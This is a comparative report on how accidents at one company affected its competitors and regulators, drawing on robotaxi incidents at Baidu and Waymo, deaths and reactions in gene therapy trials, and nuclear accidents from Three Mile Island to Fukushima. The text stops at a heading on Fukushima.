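The review ended in late June, and by late July some cities were issuing permits again. Momenta, a competitor, received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). Pony.ai had said in April that its preparations in Changsha were on schedule. It received road-testing permits there by December 1 (Monika, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*, 2026).

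Baidu had to wait longer to serve the public in Wuhan again. Residents could hail its cars from August, but only in outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Competitors therefore went roughly three months without new permits, and Baidu lost at least four months of business in its largest driverless market.

Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the Wuhan breakdown by late July. 凤凰网 attributes it to a lost connection with Baidu's remote servers, which made the cars stop where they were. A draft national standard from June 2026 would require cars to handle a bad connection safely with their own onboard systems, without relying on remote staff. The rule would apply to every manufacturer, though it isn't clear that the breakdown prompted it.

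This was at least the second time that Chinese regulators had stopped issuing permits because of Baidu. The earlier freeze, in late 2024, followed protests in Wuhan by people who feared that Baidu's robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. It lasted several months and had nothing to do with safety. Competitors can evidently be denied new permits over any public controversy that regulators associate with the whole industry.

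### Waymo's freeway ban, 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software and resumed freeway rides in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on US 101.

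On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers passenger rides and driverless testing until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Waymo said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" there, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel and continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on city streets.

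Waymo widened its halt in response to its own incidents, not a competitor's, but the same reasoning applies. If Waymo's cars in Phoenix run much the same software as those in California, a fault in one state is strong evidence of a fault in the other. Competitors that used their own software had less reason to stop.

The DMV changed only Waymo's permit, and by early December it had announced no similar limit on Tesla or on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Two weeks after the ban took effect, Zoox began running its cars in Santa Monica, at first only for employees, their families and their friends. City officials had been fighting Waymo in court over noise and traffic at its charging lots, and Hall quotes the city manager praising Zoox's "measured, collaborative approach". Zoox had been testing in the Los Angeles area since the spring of 2025, so it had probably planned the launch well before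 Waymo's latest trouble.

Federal regulators also treated Waymo and Zoox separately. In July 2026, weeks after Waymo's recall, NHTSA allowed Zoox to charge for rides in a robotaxi with no steering wheel, the first such approval in the United States. It capped the number of cars at 2,500 a year, according to Popa (2026) in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*.

It is less clear whether another robotaxi company gained Waymo's freeway passengers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that Waymo's US competitors still had a human in the car on highways when Waymo launched its freeway service that year. A passenger who lost a driverless ride to the airport was more likely to take an ordinary taxi or Uber than another robotaxi.

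### Why competitors lost in some cases and gained in others

| Incident | Harm | What authorities knew when they acted | Effect on competitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2018 | One death | Very little about the cause | A few short or partial halts; Waymo expanded |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | How the car had dragged the woman, and a dispute over what Cruise had disclosed | No major pause; Waymo grew |
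| Xiaomi, 2025 | Three deaths | Driver assistance was on until seconds before the crash | New limits on advertising and software updates for all carmakers |
| Baidu, 2026 | No reported injuries | A suspected system fault, never publicly explained | New permits frozen for about three months; existing services continued |
| Waymo, 2026 | No reported injuries | The same fault had come back after a recall | No matching limits on Zoox or Tesla |

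The severity of an accident explains little about how broadly competitors were formally restricted. Baidu's breakdown led to the broadest restriction, while Cruise's crash, which nearly killed someone, led to almost none.

What authorities knew about the cause of each crash fits the cases better. When Boston asked nuTonomy to stop, nobody could rule out a weakness shared by all self-driving cars. In the two California cases, the DMV could identify something one company had done. The Xiaomi crash fits too, because many carmakers followed the practice that worried the ministry. In Wuhan, the public never got an explanation, although the authorities may privately have known more.

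But China imposed both of the nationwide restrictions on a whole industry, while Arizona in 2018 and California in 2023 and 2026 halted only the company at fault, so the difference could simply reflect regulators' habits. A breakdown in San Francisco much like the one in Wuhan supports this explanation. In December 2025, a power cut there knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, but California did not freeze other companies' permits. This evidence is not conclusive, because everyone knew from the start that a power cut had set off the problem. An unexplained breakdown in California, or a well-explained one in China, would be a better test.

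Whether a competitor gained depended mostly on whether it had a service to sell. In 2018, there was almost no commercial service for Waymo to take from Uber, so almost the only effects that could appear quickly were lost trust and interrupted tests. By 2023, Waymo had working driverless cars and a permit to charge for rides in the city where Cruise was suspended. Zoox was in a weaker position in November 2026 because it was still opening new cities to its own employees, and Waymo had lost its freeway routes but kept its much larger business on city streets.

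## How did deaths in one gene therapy trial affect the trials of others?

Regulators in different places treated self-driving companies not involved in an accident very differently, so it is hard to separate the effect of the accident's cause from that of local habit. Gene therapy is a better test because a single agency, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), ordered the American halts. The FDA can place a trial on clinical hold, which stops it until the people running it address specific concerns. A hold may also be limited to new patients, so that those already enrolled continue treatment.

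Gene therapy puts a working gene into a patient's cells. A viral vector is a virus that researchers have modified to carry that gene into cells without causing disease. The virus can provoke the immune system or damage a cell's DNA whichever gene it carries, so trials that use the same vector share these risks.

### Who stopped after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a genetic disorder that kept his liver from breaking down ammonia properly. He controlled it with pills and a strict diet, and volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) to help advance the science. In September 1999, researchers infused a vector made from adenovirus, a common cold virus, into the artery that feeds the liver. He died four days later. His immune system had apparently attacked the virus, and his organs had failed one after another, as Thompson (2000)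 recounts in the FDA's magazine.

The FDA stopped Gelsinger's trial. On January 21, 2000, it suspended all eight trials at Penn's gene therapy institute, as Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. Thompson lists the other halts:

| Trials that stopped | Who decided | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two Schering-Plough liver cancer studies | FDA | Technical similarity to Gelsinger's trial |
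| Heart disease trials at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center, Boston | FDA | Researchers there had not followed their protocols |
| Two studies sponsored by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation | The research groups | To review their own studies |
| Hemophilia studies at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | The research groups | To review their own studies |

The FDA ordered the drug company Schering-Plough to halt two studies because both put relatively high doses of adenovirus directly into the liver, Seachrist reports for the biotechnology news service BioWorld. The studies used a different gene from the fatal trial and treated a different disease. Dozens of other gene therapy trials continued, including some that used adenovirus, so the FDA was looking at the combination of virus, dose and route. It let Schering-Plough keep treating patients already enrolled and asked for safety data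 on about 60 of them.

The FDA's suspicion had some basis. In November 1999, a Schering-Plough spokesman said, without giving details, that three liver cancer patients treated the same way as Gelsinger had suffered serious side effects (New York Times, 1999).

Of the groups Thompson lists, only the cystic fibrosis and hemophilia groups paused as peers of the Penn team. They stopped to review their studies and learn from Penn's mistakes, a more specific purpose than Toyota gave in 2018. Thompson does not report what the reviews found or whether anyone changed a protocol.

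### Reports that other researchers never saw

Penn had information that other teams could have used. The FDA found that the university had not promptly reported serious side effects in two earlier patients. Penn had also not told volunteers that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. Even after Gelsinger's death, Seachrist still reported that none of the other 17 patients in the trial had experienced significant side effects.

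Penn's reporting failures were not unusual. Researchers had to report serious adverse events, meaning deaths and serious illnesses during a trial, to both the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research. After Gelsinger's death, researchers submitted many overdue reports. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* gives an early count of 691 events, 652 of which the NIH had never seen. The NIH later raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*. Thompson quotes a former chairman of the NIH's gene therapy committee, who said researchers had properly reported only 35 to 37 of those.

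These numbers do not show that gene therapy harmed 970 people. Most trials enrolled a few very sick patients, many of whom would have deteriorated anyway. The New York Times reported that two researchers competing to grow new blood vessels in heart patients had not told the NIH about six deaths, and that both attributed the deaths to the patients' underlying illnesses. They may have been right, but a researcher with one unexplained death in a trial of 15 people can't tell whether the treatment caused it, and would learn a lot from reports of similar deaths in other trials.

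NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) explains that the law generally required the FDA to keep companies' reports confidential, so other researchers depended on the NIH for warnings. When researchers reported a death only to the FDA, as those two did, their competitors were unlikely to hear about it.

The government's response affected every gene therapy developer. On March 6, 2000, the FDA's *Dear Gene Therapy IND or Master File Sponsor Letter* (2000) gave them three months to list every batch of product, cell bank and virus bank they had ever made for possible use in studies. The next day, the US health department announced that all sponsors would have to submit plans for monitoring their trials, and that inspectors would check whether sponsors followed the plans. It also promised safety symposia about four times a year, where researchers would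 share data (HHS (2000)). In July, the NIH's advisers recommended that no trial enroll anyone until the gene therapy committee had finished reviewing it.

A company that had never used adenovirus had to do this paperwork too. The FDA also inspected 70 randomly chosen trials in more than two dozen programs, and by the fall of 2000 only one other program appeared to be in trouble. But the failure to report adverse events was widespread, so rules for every company, whatever vector it used, were a reasonable response to that part of the problem.

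### Fewer trials and fewer patents

An FDA official told Thompson in 2000 that participation in gene therapy trials was "way down" because the public did not know what to make of the news, but he gave no figure.

The number of new trials also fell, though slowly at first. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) lists 113 trials approved in 1999, 94 in 2000, 96 in 2001, 76 in 2002 and 53 in 2003. The counts for 2000 and 2001 were still higher than in any year before 1999, so Gelsinger's death seems to have stopped the field's growth more than it shrank the field. The steeper fall came later, around the time of a second accident, in France. The last figures overstate the fall because trials reach such databases late, and a 2007 update revised the later counts upward.

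Companies cut back on gene therapy research more than universities did. *Progress and setbacks* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2020) used patents to measure research activity, comparing each organization's patenting in 2003–2005 with its own in 1998–2002. Overall, gene therapy patents fell by about a tenth. Separate estimates for each type of organization imply that established drug companies filed about 23% fewer and biotechnology startups about 29% fewer, while universities and other public institutes filed about 15% more. Companies listed on a stock exchange cut back more than privately financed ones, probably because their investors could pull out more easily.

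The dot-com crash happened in the same years and could have reduced funding for any risky technology. Kapoor and Klueter therefore looked at monoclonal antibodies, another new kind of biological drug with many of the same investors and companies. Antibody patents did not fall after 2002, so a general shortage of money is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Disappointment with gene therapy's results is harder to rule out as a cause of the slump. Thompson wrote in 2000 that after ten years and more than 400 trials, little had worked. An NIH review in 1995 had already found no clear evidence that gene therapy helped patients. Investors might have lost patience even if nobody had died. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* describes a sharp decline in research funding and no steady growth in trial numbers between 1999 and 2015, and attributes both to poor results and patchy regulation as well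 as the deaths and illnesses. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* dates investors' return to about 2012. The deaths probably caused part of the slump, which lasted about a decade, but nobody can say how much.

### Three trials, then 27

In April 2000, doctors at the Necker children's hospital in Paris reported what looked like gene therapy's first clear cure. They had treated babies born without a working immune system because of X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID). The doctors removed each child's blood stem cells, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. The effect could last because a retrovirus inserts its gene permanently into the cell's DNA.

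In August 2002, one of the children, a three-year-old boy, developed an illness resembling leukemia. The FDA put three US trials for SCID on hold and let all other gene therapy trials continue, according to BioCentury. Two of the three had not enrolled anyone and were for a different form of SCID, HealthDay reports. The FDA seems to have chosen which trials to pause by disease, although the vector turned out to be the problem.

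News of a second sick child reached the FDA on December 20 and spread quickly among researchers, according to *Science* (2003). *Gene Therapy Trials Halted* (Pollack, 2003) reports that on January 14, 2003, the agency suspended 27 trials involving several hundred patients, the largest such action it had taken in gene therapy. The FDA knew of no similar illness in any of those patients and called the suspension a precaution.

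According to BioWorld, the hold stopped new patients from enrolling in active trials that used a retrovirus to put genes into blood stem cells. It therefore applied to trials for other diseases if they used the same technique, but not to the many gene therapy trials that used other vectors or other cells. Edelstein and colleagues counted 254 finished and unfinished trials that had used retroviruses, and 240 that had used adenoviruses.

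A second illness among the ten treated children made coincidence a poor explanation, and researchers soon found a mechanism that could also cause harm in other trials. The retrovirus inserts its gene at an unpredictable place in the DNA. In the sick children, the inserted gene had landed next to LMO2, a gene that can drive cancer, and disrupted the cell's control of it. Blood stem cells keep dividing for life, so one altered cell can produce many descendants.

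Researchers had worried about this complication for years. W. French Anderson, who had helped lead the first US gene therapy trial, told HealthDay that he and his colleagues had looked for it a decade earlier and found only three cases among hundreds of laboratory animals. He supported the initial hold until someone could work out what had happened in France.

At the end of February, FDA advisers concluded that trials for X-linked SCID should go ahead only for patients with no other treatment option, according to *FDA Panel Says Gene Therapy For SCID Should Be Last Resort* (Coghill, 2003). They also discussed which safeguards would let retroviral trials for other life-threatening diseases proceed. The FDA eased the hold in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, so the trials could not enroll freely for about three months.

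In 2005, a third French child developed leukemia. This time the FDA suspended only three trials, all for severe immune disorders, according to California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments After Cancers Reported*. By then the French team had treated 17 patients, of whom almost all had improved greatly and one had died of the cancer. The FDA learned less from the third case than from the second, which may be why it suspended so few trials. A broad hold would also have withheld a treatment that usually worked from children with a deadly disease.

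### Five boys with the same reaction

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lose muscle because they can't make dystrophin, a protein that muscle fibers need. By the early 2020s, several companies were testing treatments that delivered a shortened dystrophin gene using adeno-associated virus (AAV), a different virus from the one that killed Gelsinger. A few boys had severe immune reactions, but no single developer had enough cases to see a pattern.

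Four competing developers, Pfizer, Sarepta, Solid Biosciences and the French nonprofit laboratory Genethon, responded by setting up a joint working group with outside experts. The group presented its findings at a scientific meeting in May 2022, according to CGTLive's *At-Risk Genotypes for DMD Gene Therapy Identified* (2022), and published them a year later in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Dystrophin immunity after gene therapy for Duchenne's muscular dystrophy* (Bönnemann, Belluscio and colleagues, 2023) described five boys who had received three different products. An employee of each developer co-wrote the letter with researchers from the NIH and University College London.

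The group first compared what had happened to each boy and found that the illnesses had developed in very similar ways. It then compared the boys' mutations, which were also similar. All the boys lacked part of the dystrophin gene, as many boys with Duchenne do, so their immune systems had never been exposed to the corresponding part of the protein. When the treatment made their muscles produce it, their T cells, which normally kill infected cells, seem to have attacked the muscle as if it were infected. In CGTLive's *Carsten Bönnemann, MD, on Identifying At-Risk Genotypes for DMD Gene Therapy* (2022), Bönnemann, of the NIH, said the team could identify the likely trigger quickly "only by coming together with all the sponsors".

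Pooling cases across companies makes it easier to tell a real pattern from a coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one boy in ten has a mutation in a certain part of the gene. If two boys in one company's trial have severe reactions, the chance that both have the mutation by coincidence is 1 in 100. A company that checks twenty parts of the gene will find coincidences like that fairly often. If five boys across several companies' trials have severe reactions, the chance that all five have the mutation by coincidence is 1 in 100,000, so coincidence would no longer be a serious explanation.

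Later laboratory work on two patients in a Sarepta trial supported the same conclusion. According to *Immunological investigations of immune-mediated myositis following delandistrogene moxeparvovec gene therapy*, one patient lacked segments 3 to 43 of the dystrophin gene and the other lacked only segments 8 and 9, the two segments missing in both. Institut de Myologie's *Keys to understanding the risk of post-gene therapy myositis in DMD* reports that the patients' T cells reacted to the parts of the new protein made from those two segments, and that the researchers recommended excluding some patients as a result. The US prescribing information for Sarepta's product, Elevidys, rules out treatment for anyone with a deletion in either segment.

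The hazard came from the inserted gene in combination with certain patients' mutations. Because all three products used AAV, a regulator in a hurry could reasonably have suspected the virus instead and stopped every AAV trial. Once the developers knew the cause, they could exclude the boys at risk and keep treating the others. In 1999, by contrast, competitors had learned about each other's deaths and injuries mostly from newspapers and overdue reports.

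The developers had good reasons to cooperate. Each had too few cases to solve the problem alone, and an unexplained reaction in one trial could have led the FDA to stop all the trials. Sharing also carried little commercial risk, because no developer had to reveal how it made its product.

### Sarepta, 2025

Two boys with Duchenne who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure in 2025 after receiving Sarepta's Elevidys, which the FDA had already approved. NeurologyLive (2025) reports that a 51-year-old man then died of liver failure in an early trial of another Sarepta treatment, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy. The two treatments carried different genes in the same AAV vector, AAVrh74.

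Sarepta did not mention the man's death when it announced a restructuring on July 16. After the press revealed the death the next day, chief executive Douglas Ingram told investors that it had been "neither material nor central to the topics at hand", according to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*. According to the patient group PPMD (2025), Sarepta said it had reported the death to the FDA on time.

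On July 18, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle trials on hold and asked the company to voluntarily stop shipping Elevidys. Sarepta refused, but three days later it announced a pause starting July 22, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request* (2025). Within another week, the FDA recommended resuming shipments for boys who could still walk.

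The hold on the trials had a limited effect. Global Genes reports that Sarepta had already paused all but one of its limb-girdle programs in the restructuring and had finished treating patients in the remaining one.

The FDA also revoked a "platform technology" designation that it had granted to the AAVrh74 vector only a month earlier. The designation lets a company reuse evidence about a shared technology when it applies for approval of another drug. The agency said there was too little evidence that Sarepta could use the vector across several drugs without compromising safety, which cast doubt on all the new treatments that relied on it.

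Every measure in the FDA's announcement applied to Sarepta. Other developers of AAV treatments were using different virus types, inserted genes or both, and the FDA did not extend the hold to them that day. The effect on their finances is less clear. Sarepta's own shares fell by 43% between July 17 and July 21, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, but that does not show how its competitors fared. Solid Biosciences and Genethon were still developing Duchenne treatments, and families who could not get Elevidys might have turned to their trials or become too frightened to enroll in any. An event study of the other AAV developers could begin to measure the financial effect, but several of them are private or nonprofit and have no publicly traded shares.

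*Small populations, big impact*, a 2026 article on treatments for rare diseases, argues that reactions to press coverage of harm in gene therapy are sometimes disproportionate and delay other programs. This is plausible, but the Sarepta case is not obviously an example, since the FDA's orders applied only to one company's products.

### How far a shared component explains who stopped

When the FDA paused trials by developers not involved in an accident, it mostly paused those using similar technology. In May 2000, it had 206 active gene therapy applications, some covering more than one trial, but Thompson describes it stopping only two studies, both Schering-Plough's, because they resembled Gelsinger's. The 27 trials paused in 2003 all used the same type of vector and the same type of cell. The clearest exception is the first SCID hold, which included trials that were for a different form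 of the disease and had not yet treated anyone.

Burdens other than holds fell more broadly on trials called "gene therapy." Every sponsor had to send the FDA its records, and volunteers avoided gene therapy trials in general. A patient deciding whether to join a hemophilia trial is unlikely to know how its virus differs from those used in other trials.

It is harder to tell whether investors distinguished between Penn's method and the rest of the field. Two stock analysts did after Gelsinger's death. One told Seachrist that companies would probably turn to methods that did not use adenovirus, and the other did not think that one patient's death was a setback for the industry. Kapoor and Klueter counted patents for all vectors together, so their results can't show whether companies that used adenoviruses or retroviruses cut back more than the others. Counting patents separately for each vector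 would show whether companies were abandoning particular vectors or the whole field.

An accident in 2006 suggests that a failed trial does less damage to others using the same technology once that technology has proved itself. Six people in a trial suffered multiple organ failure immediately after receiving an antibody developed by the startup TeGenero. Kapoor and Klueter found that press coverage of antibodies turned sharply negative that year but soon recovered. Critics blamed the startup's inadequate testing before the trial. By 2006 antibodies had become the preferred treatment for many diseases, so doctors and investors had plenty of other evidence about them. Gene therapy had no comparable record in 1999, when Gelsinger died.

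## What did three reactor accidents cost nuclear operators elsewhere?

US utilities had run commercial reactors for about two decades before their first serious accident in 1979, a much longer record than gene therapy had in 1999. They also had less to gain from another company's accident than most businesses do. A utility was usually the only electricity supplier in its area, so households that lost faith in the owner of a damaged reactor couldn't switch to another company. Nearly all the spillovers were therefore harmful.

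### A fault that other reactors shared

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its two reactors. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but cleanup, liability and litigation cost more than $4 billion, according to *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995).

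Some other plants shared the hazard. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. Nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

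After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had other utilities shut down their seven Babcock & Wilcox reactors until they had changed some equipment and retrained operators. It let all seven restart within about three months. The NRC also stopped licensing new reactors of any make. It did not let a new plant load fuel and run at low power until February 1980, and it issued the next full-power license that August.

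### What investors expected

*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) is an event study of 83 electric utilities. Five weeks after the accident, the utilities' shares had lost an average of 4%, according to the summary in Aktar's *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (2005). The average loss was 6.6% for utilities that got at least 20% of their capacity from nuclear power and 6.9% for those with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Investors seem to have cared more about how much a utility relied on nuclear power than about who had made its reactors, although the two groups overlap.

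Hill and Schneeweis (1983) compared monthly returns at 34 nuclear and 30 non-nuclear utilities. Only the nuclear ones had significant losses, as Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) note in *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy*. Monthly returns for March 1979 don't isolate the effect of the accident, because about two weeks earlier the NRC had ordered five other plants to shut down for a review of their safety standards, according to *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors in the securities*.

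Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, followed 17 utilities that ran their own reactors and 28 that had none for 60 weeks before and after the accident. Unlike the other studies, they concluded that the accident had a negligible effect on both groups. But their test would probably have missed a loss as large as the 6.6% that Bowen and his colleagues found. Spread over 60 weeks, that loss comes to only 0.11 percentage points a week. The nuclear group's weekly returns after the accident had a standard deviation of about 2.1%, most of it unrelated to the market, so a 60-week average has a standard error of about 0.25 points.

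In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned. The reactor used graphite to sustain the reaction, whereas almost all US reactors used water, so the accident revealed little about the physical safety of US plants. Aktar nevertheless found that 99 US utilities lost an average of 2.1% in three days, or more than $7 billion in total. The 37 that neither had nor planned nuclear plants lost almost nothing. Those with reactors under construction lost 4.5%, and those already having trouble with regulators lost 5.6%.

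These last two groups had the most to lose from stricter regulators, so investors probably feared a political reaction in the United States more than a similar explosion there. Aktar's results on nearby population also fit this explanation. After Three Mile Island, utilities with many people living near their plants lost somewhat more than others, although the evidence is weak. After Chernobyl, nearby population made no measurable difference.

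The third accident began on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Ferstl and colleagues measured abnormal returns in four countries over the following week.

| Companies | Period | Average abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83 US utilities after Three Mile Island | Five weeks | −4.0% |
| 99 US utilities after Chernobyl | Three days | −2.1% |
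| Japanese nuclear companies after Fukushima, without the plant's owner | One week | −3.0% |
| Two German nuclear companies after Fukushima | One week | −6.4% |
| 17 US nuclear companies after Fukushima | One week | −3.2%, not significant |

German companies lost about twice as much as Japanese peers that week, though the German result is only marginally significant. On the first trading day after the tsunami, Germany's government had announced that it would rethink nuclear power. Eight German alternative energy companies gained an average of 40% over the same week, so the competitive effect was large but benefited a different industry.

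Japan's nuclear companies also faced a more direct cost. On April 13, news broke that they might have to help compensate the accident's victims. Every Japanese nuclear company's shares fell significantly that day, except those of Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the damaged plant.

### Higher costs and cancelled orders

The Three Mile Island accident was expensive for other US operators mainly because of how regulators responded. Rust and Rothwell cite an estimate that NRC shutdowns reduced the nuclear industry's output by about 12% in 1979. The NRC then required new control room instruments, changes to cooling systems and more inspections. The typical refueling stop lengthened from 8.3 weeks in the mid-1970s to 14.7 weeks in 1983. State regulators, who set electricity prices, also became less willing to let utilities recover their costs from customers. During the 1980s, they disallowed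 about $14 billion of spending on nuclear plants, compared with $0.7 billion on other plants.

Rust and Rothwell estimate that the change in regulation eliminated more than 90% of the profits owners could expect from continuing to run existing reactors. They built a model in which an operator decides each month whether to run, refuel or close a reactor, and calculated what profits would make operators' actual decisions sensible, rather than using figures from company accounts. They then compared 1975–1979 with 1984–1993. This method attributes to the accident almost everything else that changed between the two periods, including the falling price of fossil fuels, which made nuclear power less valuable. But a government study they cite also attributed the largest share of the rise in operating costs to NRC rules.

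The accident's effect on new construction is much more disputed. Rust and Rothwell write that stricter regulation led utilities to cancel over 100 orders after the accident and place no new ones. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* counts 117 cancelled orders from 1972 to 1990, but utilities had cancelled dozens of those by the end of 1978, before the accident.

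New reactor orders had also nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have caused that collapse. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, borrowing had become expensive, and the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled during the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. The accident probably made half-built plants slower and more expensive to finish, and it made a recovery in orders less likely.

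### How INPO works

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. By the end of 1980, every utility that ran or was building a reactor had joined, and by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). One of its main jobs is to circulate reports of malfunctions, so that operators of similar plants learn about events like the one at Davis-Besse.

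INPO also inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities, who know where a plant's weaknesses are likely to be. It then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of the member companies, so an executive whose plant does badly has to face the others. These inspections provide the outside check that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program lacked in its first decade.

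Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from a phrase that nuclear executives used to describe their position after Three Mile Island. Rees considers INPO a surprising success for self-regulation, and one of his main cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, harshly criticizing the company's management, and its top two executives soon left. The case shows that peers can put strong pressure on a company, but it also suggests that INPO's pressure worked much better once the government had closed the plant.

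Insurance gives utilities another reason to cooperate. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that US operators effectively insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. In the mid-1980s the law capped damages from an accident at about $660 million. Private insurance covered the first $160 million, and the operators of all US reactors would have shared most of the rest, at up to $5 million per reactor. After Chernobyl, Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion, which also raised the most each operator could owe. Devanney also writes that a utility would find it almost impossible to insure a plant that was not a member of INPO. The industry's own insurer uses INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

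Because the ratings are secret, a careful operator can't use a good rating to reassure the public. INPO protects the industry's shared reputation by trying to prevent accidents, but it does little to help outsiders tell its members apart. But staff may admit more to an inspector who won't publish what they say. INPO has also become close to the government. It helped the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), an official account of US nuclear safety for other governments.

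### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

David and colleagues tested whether US plants became safer after the accident. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to measure safety by, so the researchers studied unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, an emergency shutdown that stops the nuclear reaction within seconds. A scram usually means something has malfunctioned, and it puts heavy stress on equipment, which can cause further failures.

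The study covered 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 periods of operation. A reactor is more likely to have an outage just after it restarts or a long time after its last refueling, so the study's estimates of the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment account for how long the reactor had been running and how recently it had had major maintenance. Average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 than in 1976–1979, and 49% lower in 1986–1991. It fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and did not rise significantly at any.

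All the plants were improving with age, which could explain some of the decline. But plants usually improve fastest when they are young, and these improved faster in their second decade than in their first. This fits the timing of the reforms, many of which took years to complete. For example, utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators for training in 1979 and 71 in 1988.

The worst plants improved the most, which would make sense if INPO and the NRC had concentrated on them. The pattern could also be regression to the mean, in which unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the best plants didn't get worse. That doesn't rule it out, because the best plants would also have seemed stable if a general improvement had offset their own regression to the mean. But regression to the mean can't explain why the average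 risk fell by half.

David and colleagues say they can't establish how much of the decline the reforms caused. Every US plant was subject to the reforms, so the study has no comparison group. Outages are also an imperfect measure of danger. Before the accident, the plant with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had the same valve flaw as the damaged one. Still, the size and timing of the decline make it likely that operators learned something from another company's accident, under pressure from INPO and the NRC.

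### Reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

The world's nuclear operators copied the American model after Chernobyl. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members review one another's plants and share reports of malfunctions. Soviet and Western operators both joined, even though their reactors had little in common and the Cold War had not quite ended.

Chernobyl may have affected other countries most through the plants they did not build. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports an estimate by Makarin, Qian and Wang that the accident reduced the number of nuclear plants worldwide by 389 over 38 years. The researchers extended the pre-1986 trend in construction and compared it with what countries built. Almost the whole gap was in democracies. They also estimate that people in democracies lost more than 318 million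 years of life to air pollution that the missing plants would have prevented.

The estimate depends heavily on that trend. The world had roughly 389 reactors in 1986, so adding that many more assumes that the boom of the 1970s and early 1980s would have gone on for decades. It almost certainly would not have in the United States, where the 32 reactors still under construction at the beginning of 1986 were the last of those ordered before 1979, and utilities had no newer orders. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) says that Chernobyl ended US construction, but the lack of new orders would soon have ended it anyway. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which made alternatives to nuclear power cheaper.

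The contrast between democracies and other countries is better evidence, because cheap oil affected both. The paper offers a political explanation. According to the abstract in Lewis's *Real Green* (2024), campaign donations from fossil fuel interests in the United States became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power after the accident. A rival industry can therefore prolong the harm from an accident.

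Delays may also have made the remaining plants more dangerous. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the paper, found that countries kept older, less safe plants running longer as new ones fell behind schedule.

### Running or stopping after Fukushima

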